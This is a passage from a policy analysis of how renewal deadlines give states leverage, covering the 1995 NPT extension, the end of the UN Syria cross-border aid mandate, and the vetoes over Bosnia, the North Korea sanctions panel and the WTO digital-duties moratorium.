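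Supporters of indefinite extension knew of the argument that non-nuclear states would lose their leverage under a permanent treaty. Westdal told Welsh in 1995 that Canada wanted to show "that the argument was wrong", and he offered the new political commitments as the answer. The argument therefore dates from 1995 and came from opponents of a permanent treaty. The claim that supporters wanted permanence in order to remove that leverage goes beyond what they said then or have said since.

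The two motives are also difficult to separate. The non-nuclear states would have had leverage at each renewal because the treaty might have ended then, so supporters who wanted to remove that uncertainty had to remove the leverage too.

### How the majority formed

In September 1994, supporters of indefinite extension did not have the votes. Barely half of the parties came to the preparatory meeting that month, which alarmed Western diplomats because every absent state counted against them. At the meeting, Iran asked how the conference would vote if it had several proposals. Western delegations disliked the question because it implied that indefinite extension was only one of several valid choices.

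The Western states and Russia responded by lobbying governments around the world. Michael Weston, who led the British delegation, called it the most extensive lobbying campaign he had ever known. It reached countries that had no diplomats in New York, and it persuaded some governments to join the treaty as well as support its extension. Some governments reported offers of aid and trade, and others reported threats, so in this case the supporters of renewal were the ones using linkage.

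Supporters of indefinite extension probably had to offer little for many of these votes. Only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities, and the Acronym Institute reported that for many of the others the treaty's duration was a remote question, on which they would gladly promise support in return for commercial favours. If one government asked for too much, the supporters could also turn to another, as A could in the earlier three-state example. Westdal rejected the idea that threats or bribes had decided the outcome, and said that most governments simply wanted a respectful hearing.

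The White House also dealt with individual opponents. It asked Venezuela to remove its chief delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat, who had promoted a 25-year extension, and Venezuela did so. Clinton contacted Mexico's president about Miguel Marín Bosch, an ambassador known for his independent line on disarmament. Mexico was then in a currency crisis and depended heavily on American help. Indonesia, the coordinator of the non-aligned states, was harder to persuade. Clinton wrote to President Suharto that the United States would look favourably on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, which it had previously refused to endorse. Indonesian officials still told Graham that the conference would adopt rolling 25-year periods.

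This pressure led to a dispute over whether the vote should be secret. Most non-aligned states wanted a secret vote to protect themselves from retaliation. Western states wanted an open one, and US Vice President Al Gore told the conference that secrecy would undermine "the democratic spirit". The delegates had still not settled the question when the conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995.

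Two days later, Nzo announced that South Africa supported indefinite extension in principle and proposed the principles from Pretoria, along with a stronger review process. He also opposed a vote, because a bare majority would weaken the treaty. The speech made it very hard for the non-aligned states to unite against permanence. More than a hundred of the treaty's members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, enough to adopt rolling periods on their own. But when the movement's ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference, they could not agree on any option, so their governments were free to decide separately.

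Canada, meanwhile, was collecting sponsors for a resolution on indefinite extension. Only 16 states had publicly supported that option in January. By the end of the second week of the conference, 60 had signed the resolution, and after Bandung the number rose quickly. On 5 May, the deadline for proposals, Canada submitted its text on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later, making 111. Indonesia and ten others proposed 25-year rolling periods, and three more states later joined them. Mexico submitted a third text, combining indefinite extension with recommendations on disarmament.

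On paper this was well above the 90 votes needed. Du Preez doubts that all the sponsors would have voted for the resolution. He recalls non-aligned diplomats admitting that they had signed without instructions from home, and he thinks many non-aligned sponsors would have preferred rolling periods in a vote. He also cites a survey of delegations' statements by two advocacy groups, which found 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional indefinite extension and about 92 undecided or in favour of something else. The survey probably understates the support, because some governments backed permanence while also asking for progress on disarmament. Westdal also pointed out that some Arab and African states favoured permanence but did not sign, out of respect for Egypt and South Africa. The resolution would have failed only if at least 22 sponsors had withdrawn their support and no other states had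 replaced them.

The list mattered even if some of the governments that signed it were not firmly committed. Westdal aimed to build momentum until governments saw which way the decision would go. At that point, he explained, holding out became more damaging and less useful.

### A decision without a vote

The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, originally hoped for rolling 25-year periods, which he thought could win general agreement. Graham told him repeatedly that the United States would vote only for indefinite extension and would be content to win by one vote. Dhanapala then looked for a form of indefinite extension that its opponents could tolerate. He gathered about 25 delegations for private consultations and gave them South Africa's drafts as a starting point.

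Dhanapala's solution was to word the decision of 11 May so that the treaty would continue in force indefinitely "as a majority exists" among the parties for extending it that way. A government could accept that the majority existed without claiming to belong to it. Dhanapala also avoided the word "consensus". Nabil Fahmy, an adviser on the Egyptian delegation, had warned him that Egypt would object to the word because it implied support, but might accept a decision "without a vote".

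Dhanapala put the decisions to the conference, heard no objection and declared them adopted. The opponents then explained their positions. Malaysia's representative insisted that there had been no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria's representative said that his country could not support indefinite extension but would not stand in the way of the majority. In all, 174 states took part in the decision; North Korea had announced two days earlier that it would not take part in adopting any.

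The conference ended on 12 May without agreement on a final declaration about how well the parties had carried out the treaty. The nuclear powers wanted approval for what they had done in the previous five years, while the non-aligned states wanted a programme for the future.

### What permanence cost its supporters

The extension was one of three decisions the conference took together. Another strengthened the review process by adding preparatory meetings that would discuss substance as well as procedure, so that the parties would meet in four years out of every five. Indonesia had asked for this change near the end of the conference, and Graham agreed immediately, without instructions from Washington.

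The parties made their disarmament promises in the decision on principles and objectives. They agreed to complete a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The nuclear powers promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the "ultimate goal", but kept any disarmament timetable out of the decision. Mexico had wanted testing to stop until the ban took effect, but China and France weakened this to a promise of "utmost restraint". China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the decision and said it was keeping that promise.

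Berdennikov and Weston both said later that the principles required nothing their governments were unwilling to give. France was more reluctant to accept the 1996 date and agreed only under heavy pressure. The United States was prepared to concede more than it had to. According to Onderco and Nuti, it would have considered a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty, although China opposed moving on the issue, and nobody forced the Americans to make the offer.

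The drafters also listed the package's three decisions on separate lines so that nobody could read the extension as conditional on the other two. Graham told reporters on 11 May that the extension was legally binding and the other decisions were politically binding. Iran's representative still described the outcome as "conditional indefinite extension". Governments could explain the package at home however suited them, but on Graham's reading the treaty would remain in force even if the nuclear powers broke every promise they had made that day.

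The non-nuclear states could not demand much more, because the supporters of indefinite extension could win by a vote. Berdennikov said that if the non-aligned states had insisted on a disarmament timetable, there would have been no agreed principles, and the supporters would have adopted indefinite extension by vote. Once Canada had collected enough signatures to win a vote, the treaty's survival no longer depended on concessions, but the supporters still made them to avoid a divisive ballot that would have damaged its authority. The Acronym Institute estimated that, without the accompanying decisions, as many as a third of the parties might have refused to accept indefinite extension.

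### A bloc with leverage, and one state that found some

Under Article X.2, no single state could block the extension. Its opponents could do so only as a bloc, by keeping at least 89 parties from voting for it. Onderco recounts that before the conference, the Western states and Russia, which supported the extension, thought their most important task was to split the Non-Aligned Movement. Its members had little in common on this question. Some cared mainly about disarmament and others about access to nuclear technology. William Potter, an American scholar who advised Kyrgyzstan's delegation, recalled that the country's main concern was the environmental damage from uranium mining.

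Egypt nevertheless obtained a concession almost alone. Its diplomats had concluded that they could not stop indefinite extension. But Dhanapala and the nuclear powers were by then determined to avoid a vote, and any delegation could force one by asking for it. Egypt made it known that it would accept a vote on both the extension and a resolution about the Middle East, or on neither, but not on only one of them.

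The bargaining lasted until the evening before the decision. The Arab states wanted the resolution to call on Israel by name to join the treaty, and the United States refused. As Graham remembers it, the negotiators considered naming all the states in the region that had not joined, until Oman, Djibouti and the United Arab Emirates said they did not want to be named. Egypt would not sponsor a text that did not name Israel, so the United States, Britain and Russia did. Graham recalls that the Russian delegate agreed on condition that he could read it first. The final resolution called on all states in the region to join the treaty and endorsed a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

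Egypt's threat was a small hold-up because Egypt could deny the others only the appearance of unity. The treaty would have continued without its consent. If extension had required unanimity, Egypt could have bargained over the treaty's survival, and so could Syria, whose representative told the conference on 11 May that his country could not agree to any extension until Israel joined the treaty.

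## How did renewal votes end the United Nations aid route into Syria?

Unlike the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who could outvote any single opponent of renewal, the Security Council members who wanted to keep the Syrian aid route open could not override Russia's veto. Between 2020 and early 2023 they gave up three of the route's four crossings and accepted shorter renewals because otherwise the mandate would have ended. In July 2023 the two sides rejected each other's terms and the mandate lapsed, which by then did Russia and its Syrian ally very little harm.

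### What the Council authorised in 2014

In February 2014, three years into Syria's civil war, the UN Security Council demanded in resolution 2139 that all sides let aid through. The government of Bashar al-Assad largely ignored it. By June the number of people in need had risen from 9.3 million to 10.8 million, according to *Syria* (2014), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The UN's humanitarian chief, Valerie Amos, presented evidence that the government was using aid distribution as a tactic of war.

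Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg were the penholders, the Council members who led the drafting of a stronger resolution. Syria agreed in principle to let aid in through four border crossings that it did not control, but insisted on redistributing the goods itself, which would have let Damascus withhold them from opposition areas. On 2 July the penholders proposed that the UN tell Damascus what each convoy carried without asking for its approval. Russia had first insisted on all of Syria's conditions, but it accepted this proposal. It had already persuaded the penholders to drop any reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

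The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2165 on 14 July 2014. It allowed UN agencies and their partners to use the crossings at Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, Al Yarubiyah on the Iraqi border and Al-Ramtha on the Jordanian border (UN, 2014). UN monitors would watch the trucks being loaded in the neighbouring countries to confirm that they carried only aid. The UN's humanitarian office estimated that the crossings might help it reach 1.3 to 2.5 million more people.

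The monitoring arrangement and the permission to use the crossings would "expire 180 days from the adoption of this resolution". The other paragraphs, including the demands on the warring parties, had no end date.

The reason for the 180-day limit is uncertain. Security Council Report describes weeks of argument over Chapter VII, sanctions and local ceasefires, but none over the limit, and neither Russia nor China mentioned it when explaining its vote. Both objected to overriding a government's control of its borders, so a short trial was probably easier for them to accept. In 2020 Russia called the arrangement an "urgent and temporary exceptional measure", though by then it had a reason to stress that it was temporary.

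Without an expiry clause, Russia would have needed nine votes to close the crossings, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed the closure. But Russia might never have accepted the resolution on those terms.

### From four crossings to one

The first three renewals passed unanimously. In December 2014 no member opposed continuing the mandate, and members argued mostly about how much the text should say about terrorism. Russia and China began to abstain in 2017 and first vetoed a renewal in December 2019.

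| Resolution | Date | Term | Crossings | Vetoes before adoption | Main concessions to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2165 | July 2014 | 180 days | 4 | None | No mention of Chapter VII |
| 2191, 2258, 2332 | December 2014, 2015, 2016 | 12 months each | 4 | None | None on crossings or term |
| 2393, 2449 | December 2017, 2018 | 12 months each | 4 | None | None on crossings or term |
| 2504 | January 2020 | 6 months | 2 | One, by Russia and China | Two crossings closed, term halved |
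| 2533 | July 2020 | 12 months | 1 | Two, by Russia and China | Another crossing closed |
| 2585 | July 2021 | 6 months plus 6 | 1 | None | Wording on front-line deliveries, repairs and reporting |
| 2642 | July 2022 | 6 months | 1 | One, by Russia | Shorter term |
| 2672 | January 2023 | 6 months | 1 | None | Shorter term kept |
| None | July 2023 | 9 months proposed | 1 | One, by Russia | Mandate lapsed |

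Belgium, Germany and Kuwait, the penholders in December 2019, had agreed to leave out the fourth crossing, which the UN had not used for 18 months. They also told the Council they were willing to cut the term to six months, according to the Council's record of the meeting. Russia and China still vetoed their draft. Russia's rival text, which would have kept only the two Turkish crossings for six months (Security Council Report, 2020), won five votes.

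On 10 January 2020, hours before the mandate expired, the Council adopted resolution 2504, with the two crossings and six-month term that Russia had proposed three weeks earlier. The penholders had kept the Iraqi crossing in their text until that day, then removed it to secure adoption, according to Security Council Report's *February 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Forty UN convoys had used that crossing in the previous year, according to the International Rescue Committee (2020), an aid organisation. The United Kingdom and the United States thought the new mandate far too small, but they abstained rather than veto it. A veto would have let the mandate expire, so their choice was much like the one Oregon's voters faced over school levies.

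Six months later the Council voted on five drafts in less than a week. Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) traces the bargaining, which began with Russia's demand to close Bab al-Salam and renew only Bab al-Hawa, for six months. Belgium and Germany proposed keeping both crossings open for twelve months, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. They then vetoed a six-month version that all thirteen other members supported. Two Russian drafts won only four votes each, though the second offered to renew Bab al-Hawa for twelve months instead of six. On the evening of the deadline, Belgium and Germany asked for three more months at Bab al-Salam, and Russia refused.

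The next day, 11 July, the Council adopted resolution 2533, which authorised aid through only the Bab al-Hawa crossing for twelve months. The penholders gained a longer term than Russia had first offered but lost a crossing. Russia also proposed an amendment asking the Secretary-General to report on the humanitarian effects of sanctions against Syria. It did not pass, but Russian and Chinese amendments in that vote won as many as eight of the nine votes they needed.

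South Africa and Viet Nam had voted for both Russian drafts. Security Council Report takes this as a sign that they would support any text that kept the aid moving. The deadline put more pressure on members than usual because the pandemic had forced them to vote in writing, and each vote could take 24 hours.

The UN (2020) reported that summer that, after the closure, trucks bound for northern Aleppo had to take a longer route from Bab al-Hawa, on poor and often congested roads, and cross lines of control. No later resolution reopened a closed crossing. The penholders tried to restore Al Yarubiyah in 2020 and 2021, but dropped the proposal both times to get a renewal.

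### The deal of 2021

In 2021 Russia settled the main terms directly with the United States. Presidents Biden and Putin had met in June, and officials from both countries discussed the outlines of a deal on 2 July. According to Security Council Report's *August 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021), Russia wanted more support for *cross-line* deliveries, which bring aid from government-held areas across the front line and so would give Damascus control over the goods. It also wanted support for "early recovery" projects, such as repairs to water systems, schools and clinics. Western governments were wary of these projects because they might strengthen Assad. Russia apparently brought up sanctions as well, but the United States refused to discuss them.

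Russia got its wording on cross-line aid, early recovery and reporting, but it wanted the mandate to last six months, while other Council members wanted twelve. The compromise extended the mandate for six months and then for six more, "subject to the issuance of the Secretary General's substantive report". France, the United Kingdom and the United States announced that this meant twelve months. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, agreed that "six plus six is twelve", but said that the second half depended on progress in Syria.

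Western states held that the mandate would continue past the halfway point unless the Council acted to stop it, while Russia held that it would continue only if conditions improved. The ambiguity spared the Council one renewal vote, because the second six months went ahead without a new resolution.

On 8 July 2022 Russia vetoed the penholders' draft resolution, this time without China, and Russia's own draft won only two votes (Security Council Report, 2022). The mandate expired before the Council agreed to renew it for another six months. In January 2023 the Council extended the mandate for six more months, until 10 July.

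### The last renewal

Earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria on 6 February 2023. A week later the Syrian government opened two crossings from Turkey, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, to UN aid for three months. In May it extended its permission to August. *The Demise of the Syria Cross-Border Aid Mechanism* (Landgren, Redhal and colleagues, 2023) notes that people in talks with Council members and UN officials cited these crossings as a possible model for aid if the mandate ended.

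On 29 June the new penholders, Brazil and Switzerland, proposed renewing the Bab al-Hawa mandate for twelve months. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* recounts the negotiations that followed day by day. The United Kingdom and the United States wanted the mandate to cover the two crossings opened after the earthquake as well. Russia insisted on six months. China said that a twelve-month term would require stronger wording on cross-line aid and early recovery, so the penholders strengthened that wording and added support for clearing mines. Russia objected to the revised text on 7 July and circulated its own.

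The Russian draft also renewed Bab al-Hawa, but only until 10 January 2024. It asked the Secretary-General for a special report on the effects of sanctions. The draft also called for the "non-interference of unilateral sanctions in the humanitarian operations" (Lederer, 2023, *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey after Security Council fails*).

On 10 July, the last day of the mandate, the Council's three African members and the United Arab Emirates suggested renewing it for nine months, and all ten elected members supported this. A nine-month mandate would last until April, whereas the one Russia proposed would end in the middle of winter, when people most needed aid. Later that day the Emirates passed on changes that Russia and Syria wanted, including a six-month term that would be extended by three months if the Syrian government consented in writing. Both sides were now discussing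 a mandate that could last nine months, but they disagreed over whether the Syrian government should be able to end it after six. The penholders left the changes out because they thought most members would reject them.

The mandate expired that night. The next morning thirteen members voted for the nine-month draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to the Council's *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2023). Nebenzia then warned that the aid route could close if the Council did not adopt Russia's draft, and he ruled out a technical rollover "for any time period". A rollover of even a few weeks would have kept the trucks moving while the talks continued, but it would have relieved the pressure on the other members to accept Russia's terms.

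The Council then voted on the Russian draft. China and Russia supported it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it, and the ten elected members abstained. A permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only when the draft would otherwise have passed. This one had only two of the nine votes it needed, so the three Western votes were not vetoes. *Draft resolutions not adopted since 1990 owing to insufficient votes* (2020) lists Russia's earlier drafts on Syria, which also failed for lack of votes.

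After the vote, the two sides disagreed about how much Russia had turned down. Massoud reports in *UN ends aid to northern Syria from Turkey after Security Council fails* that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told reporters that the Russians "were given practically everything that they wanted". Replying to similar claims in the Council chamber, Nebenzia said that the provisions on cross-line aid, mines, refugees and early recovery belonged in the text anyway and were not concessions. He also said that the problem was the draft's content rather than the length of its term, although Russia had resisted a twelve-month term from the start.

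### Did the United Nations need the Council's permission?

When the mandate lapsed, the UN stopped sending aid through Bab al-Hawa. Some international lawyers had argued since 2014 that the UN did not need the Council's permission to use the crossings. The law of armed conflict generally requires relief agencies to have the consent of the state concerned, but the state may not withhold it arbitrarily. These lawyers concluded that if a government refuses without a valid reason, for example to starve an area its opponents hold, the UN may deliver the aid anyway.

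Resolution 2165 gave this argument some support, as its preamble noted the Secretary-General's view that arbitrarily withholding consent to open the necessary crossings violated international humanitarian law. In July 2023 several governments made a similar argument in the General Assembly, which now debates every veto. Costa Rica's representative supported continued UN deliveries, saying that "Allowing aid is not a privilege, it is a duty of States", according to the UN's *In Meeting Following Russian Federation's Veto of Cross-Border Aid Text*.

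Critics answered that one state's breach of law does not give others the right to enter its territory. On their view, an unlawful refusal to admit aid may justify protests or other countermeasures, but only the Security Council can override it. Somebody would also have to decide when a refusal was arbitrary. A government that the UN had bypassed could also retaliate against UN staff elsewhere in the country. Russia and Syria went further, saying that the crossings violated Syrian sovereignty even with the Council's approval.

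The UN acted as though the critics were right, or at least as though ignoring them was too risky. On 14 July its humanitarian office told Council members that Syria's permission could be a basis for it "to lawfully conduct cross-border humanitarian operations". Nine years of Council mandates had made it harder to argue that the UN needed neither a mandate nor Syria's permission. If the UN had been prepared to continue without either, the veto would have given Russia much less leverage, because a lapse in the mandate would not have stopped the trucks.

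### What happened to the aid

On 10 July, the final day of the mandate, 99 aid trucks crossed from Turkey into north-west Syria, 79 of them through Bab al-Hawa. Over the next few weeks only 21 crossed in total, all through Bab al-Salam, according to Security Council Report's *Syria*. The figure for 10 July may be unusually high, because agencies had been moving supplies into Syria before the deadline. But Bab al-Hawa had carried about 85 percent of the UN aid that reached the region by truck from Turkey, and the UN said the other two crossings could not make up the difference.

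When traffic fell, the agencies drew on stored supplies, which protected the region's 4.1 million people from some of the immediate effects. The fall in traffic therefore does not measure how much less aid people received. The trucks began using Bab al-Hawa again in September.

On 13 July, two days after the veto, Syria's ambassador wrote that Syria would permit the UN to use the Bab al-Hawa crossing for six months "in full cooperation and coordination with the Syrian Government". Under the letter's terms, UN staff could not communicate with "terrorist organizations" or the administrations connected with them, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent would supervise the distribution of aid.

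The UN's humanitarian office called these two conditions unacceptable because its staff could not work safely without talking to the groups that controlled the area, and neither of the two organisations proposed as supervisors was present there. Landgren and colleagues describe how the two sides settled the matter in letters on 5 and 6 August. The UN would cooperate with Damascus and keep a version of its own monitoring at the border. The UN said the two organisations' involvement "may be explored when circumstances permit". Syria also extended its permission for the two earthquake crossings until November.

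The aid route now depended on renewals by Damascus instead of the Council, so Syria could close Bab al-Hawa without Russia's veto by letting its permission expire. The United Kingdom's ambassador complained that the Syrian government had control, and European governments objected that six months was too short for planning. In practice, Damascus kept renewing its permission for short periods.

The Council's members also disagreed about what else had ended. Russia argued that all the provisions of the previous resolutions had lapsed, including the UN's duty to report to the Council on aid in Syria. Others thought that only the authorisation for the crossings had expired. Resolution 2165 supports the second view, because its expiry clause covered only the crossings and the monitoring.

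In December 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that controlled much of the north-west, led an offensive that overthrew Assad. His government had refused to let aid into the area, but the new government came from there and had no similar reason to cut off supplies. The UN continued to bring aid across the Turkish border with the new authorities' permission, and the Council did not revive the mandate.

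### Was this a hold-up?

Russia's conduct until 2023 looks much like hold-up. It vetoed renewals, received concessions and then let a smaller mandate pass. Security Council Report observes that Russian vetoes seemed to have become part of the negotiations, since each led to new drafts and eventually to an acceptable text. Twice in 2020, the Council rejected a Russian draft and soon afterwards adopted the same crossings and term that the draft had proposed.

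Most of what Russia obtained, however, reduced the mandate. A state that wanted other concessions in return for keeping the aid route open would have had little reason to close three of its crossings, since each closure left other states with less to bargain for. In July 2020 Russia said it wanted "the gradual closure of the crossing points" and the end of the whole arrangement. It argued that the mandate violated Syrian sovereignty and that aid should cross the front lines with the government's cooperation. In 2023 Nebenzia added that Western governments were supplying terrorists in Idlib, the province at the centre of the area. These stated reasons fit the concessions Russia obtained well, so they are not obviously a cover for some other demand.

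The demands on sanctions and reconstruction are better evidence of hold-up. They were a form of linkage, because meeting them would not have changed who could bring aid through Bab al-Hawa. In the General Assembly debate the Netherlands, speaking also for Belgium and Luxembourg, accused Russia of demanding sanctions relief and reconstruction in exchange for access. But Russia won little of this. The Council rejected Russia's wording on sanctions in 2020, and the United States kept sanctions out of the 2021 deal. Russia did win the wording on early recovery, but France said right after that vote that it and its European partners would not pay for reconstruction or lift sanctions until a credible political process was under way.

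It is harder to explain why Russia, if it opposed the mandate, did not end it sooner. Landgren and colleagues suggest that the annual negotiation suited both Russia and Syria because they could use it to criticise sanctions and promote cross-line aid. Russia may also have wanted to avoid blame for cutting off aid to millions of people.

By July 2023 a lapse had become more attractive to Russia. Syria had shown after the earthquakes that it could open crossings on its own authority, so ending the mandate no longer had to mean ending the aid. The Arab League had voted to readmit Syria. The war in Ukraine had already badly damaged Russia's relations with the Western members, so Russia had less goodwill to lose. The other members therefore had to offer more for Russia's consent to a renewal.

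Russia still said that it would renew the mandate for six months, which suggests that it would have accepted renewal on some terms. But it risked little by saying so, because nobody expected the Council to adopt its draft. The change it sought through the Emirates shows its aims more clearly, since it would have kept the crossing open after six months only with Syria's written consent. Two days after the veto, Syria granted a six-month permission of its own. Russia could therefore get nearly everything it was asking for by refusing renewal, and the other members had little left to offer to make renewal more attractive.

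The Western members may also have wrongly expected another round of negotiations, since Russia had returned to the talks after each earlier veto. The sudden end surprised many of the diplomats and UN officials involved. The Western members rejected a six-month Council mandate, and the UN instead got a six-month permission from Damascus that expired three days later than Russia's draft would have. Accepting the draft would have kept the Council's monitoring in place through the autumn, but it would also have given Russia another chance to make the same demands in January.

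## Where else has a renewal been used as leverage?

Several other governments have used renewals as leverage, as Russia did over Syria, and their success depended on how badly the other side needed the agreement to continue. In 2002 the United States won a year's immunity for its peacekeepers by vetoing the renewal of a United Nations mission in Bosnia. Hungary obtained small concessions from the European Union in 2025. Russia's demands over North Korea, Brazil's over farm trade and the United States' over nuclear arms all failed, because the other side was unwilling to concede what was asked or could wait without much harm.

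| Case | Renewal rule | Who withheld consent | Main demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Bosnia, 2002 | Nine Security Council votes and no veto | United States | Immunity from the International Criminal Court | One year of immunity, which the Council renewed once |
| UN panel on North Korea, 2024 | Nine Security Council votes and no veto | Russia | A yearly expiry date for the sanctions | The panel ended and the sanctions continued |
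| Moratorium on digital customs duties, 2026 | Consensus of 166 members | Brazil and Turkey | A shorter extension and, for Brazil, progress on agriculture | The moratorium lapsed |
| EU sanctions on Russia, 2025 | Unanimity of 27 members every six months | Hungary | Energy assurances and the removal of names | Renewal with small concessions |
| New START, 2020–21 | Agreement of both parties | United States | Limits on more warheads, and talks with China | Extension on unchanged terms |

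### Bosnia and the International Criminal Court

In June 2002 the United States made its consent to extending the UN mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina conditional on immunity for American peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court, which it had not joined and which was due to open on 1 July. The mission, which monitored and trained the local police, needed only an extension to the end of the year, when the European Union was due to take over. The American demand was a case of linkage, since the dispute over the Court had little to do with policing in Bosnia.

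A ten-day technical extension moved the deadline for renewing the UN mission in Bosnia to 30 June 2002, the day before the International Criminal Court opened. The United States vetoed a longer extension that day. Thirteen Security Council members voted for it and Bulgaria abstained, according to the United Nations (2002) record of the meeting. The same draft resolution would have authorised the NATO-led military force in Bosnia for another year.

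Only 46 American police officers were serving in the mission, and France's ambassador said the simplest solution would have been to withdraw them. He also suggested that the United States could make agreements with host countries, or ask the Council to defer particular cases under Article 16 of the Court's statute. But the United States wanted protection for its people in all UN operations. In May it had voted for a mission in East Timor, expecting the Council to settle the question before July. When that didn't happen, the Bosnia mandate was the next to need its vote.

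The threat was credible because the United States would lose little if a mission in its final months closed early. The other members, however, had to consider every peacekeeping mandate that would later come up for renewal. Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that the dispute might affect all UN peace operations. Human Rights Watch's *US Veto Betrays Bosnian People* (2002) accused the United States of holding the people of Sarajevo and Srebrenica hostage and urged the Council to stand its ground.

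The United States still allowed the mission to continue during the talks. UN News' *Security Council extends UN mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina until 15 July* (2002) records that the Council extended the mandate for three days immediately after the veto, and then until 15 July. This is consistent with the United States wanting a concession rather than an end to the mission. Russia, by contrast, refused any rollover of the Syrian mandate in 2023.

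On 12 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1422 and then extended the mission. In the resolution, the Council asked the Court not to begin cases for 12 months against peacekeepers from states that had not joined it. The United States had wanted permanent immunity, but Article 16 allows the Council to request a deferral for only 12 months at a time. The Council said it intended to renew the request each July for as long as necessary.

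The United States now wanted to keep a measure that was due to expire, and its veto could not renew it. In June 2003 the Council renewed the immunity with 12 votes, while France, Germany and Syria abstained. A year later, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Annan spoke out against another renewal. The United States could not get the nine votes it needed, withdrew its draft and let the immunity lapse. If the immunity had had no end date, the United States could have kept it in force by vetoing any resolution to end it.

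The United States did not threaten other peacekeeping mandates again in 2004, although it could have. It was then seeking the Council's support for the transfer of power in Iraq, so another confrontation would probably have done it more harm than the one in 2002.

### The monitors of the North Korea sanctions

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the mandate of the panel that monitored them lapsed unless the Council renewed it. Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* describes the panel as eight experts, established in 2009, who gathered and analysed information for the Council's sanctions committee. The Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for 14 years when it came up again in 2024.

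This time Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to expire each year unless the Council renewed them. It could then have ended them by vetoing a renewal. Russia was using its leverage over a small expiring mandate to seek the same leverage over the whole sanctions regime.

The United States, which drafted the renewal, refused this demand but made smaller concessions over a month of talks. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), the fifth draft made the panel's midterm report confidential. It also changed the sanctions committee's reports to the Council from every 90 days to every 120, as China had proposed, and included a statement that the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by April 2025.

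On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the draft resolution to extend the expert panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024). Malta's representative said that most members had supported a technical rollover. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April.

Russia probably wasn't offering to keep the panel in return for a concession. The panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, and several governments accused Moscow of buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Russia said the panel was biased and the sanctions outdated. If Russia only wanted to end the panel, it could demand a yearly expiry date for the sanctions without caring whether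 the others refused.

The veto removed the Council's monitors but left the obligations of North Korea and every other UN member unchanged. In October 2024 eleven governments announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in the *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2024). The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the team has no Council mandate, Russia cannot veto its renewal.

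The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) covers North Koreans working abroad, whom all UN members were supposed to send home by 2019. It estimates that there are 35,600 to 101,280 of these workers in at least 17 countries. Their work brought the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The ranges are wide because workers whom governments have reason to hide are hard to count.

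The report draws on information from the participating governments and public sources. The team wrote to 35 countries before publication and included their replies where they offered something new. But nearly all the workers the report describes are in China and Russia, which are not members of the team and can dismiss its findings as those of their rivals. The eleven governments regard the team as an incomplete substitute for the old panel. In FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, they urged the Council to restore the panel at full strength.

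Governments can still act on the team's findings. In late October 2026 the eleven members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea replied that sanctions would not work.

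### The moratorium on digital customs duties

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed to a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books. They generally renewed it for about two years at a time, by consensus. The moratorium is the closest existing parallel to an AI halt that lapses unless its members renew it, because it commits governments to refrain from something for a limited period.

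Members have never agreed on what counts as an electronic transmission. The term probably covers digitised goods and might cover the content of streaming services, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Developing countries that oppose a long moratorium say it denies them potential tax revenue. At their conference in 2024, members extended the moratorium until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

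That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in the last week of March 2026. The United States wanted a permanent moratorium, and Brazil offered two more years. Zawya's *WTO suffers fresh blow after reform push hits wall in Cameroon* reports that negotiators then drafted a plan for four years plus a one-year buffer, while Brazil's suggestion of four years with a review halfway through did not win enough support. USTR, the American trade office, says in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that in the early hours of 30 March, Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that the other 164 members had accepted.

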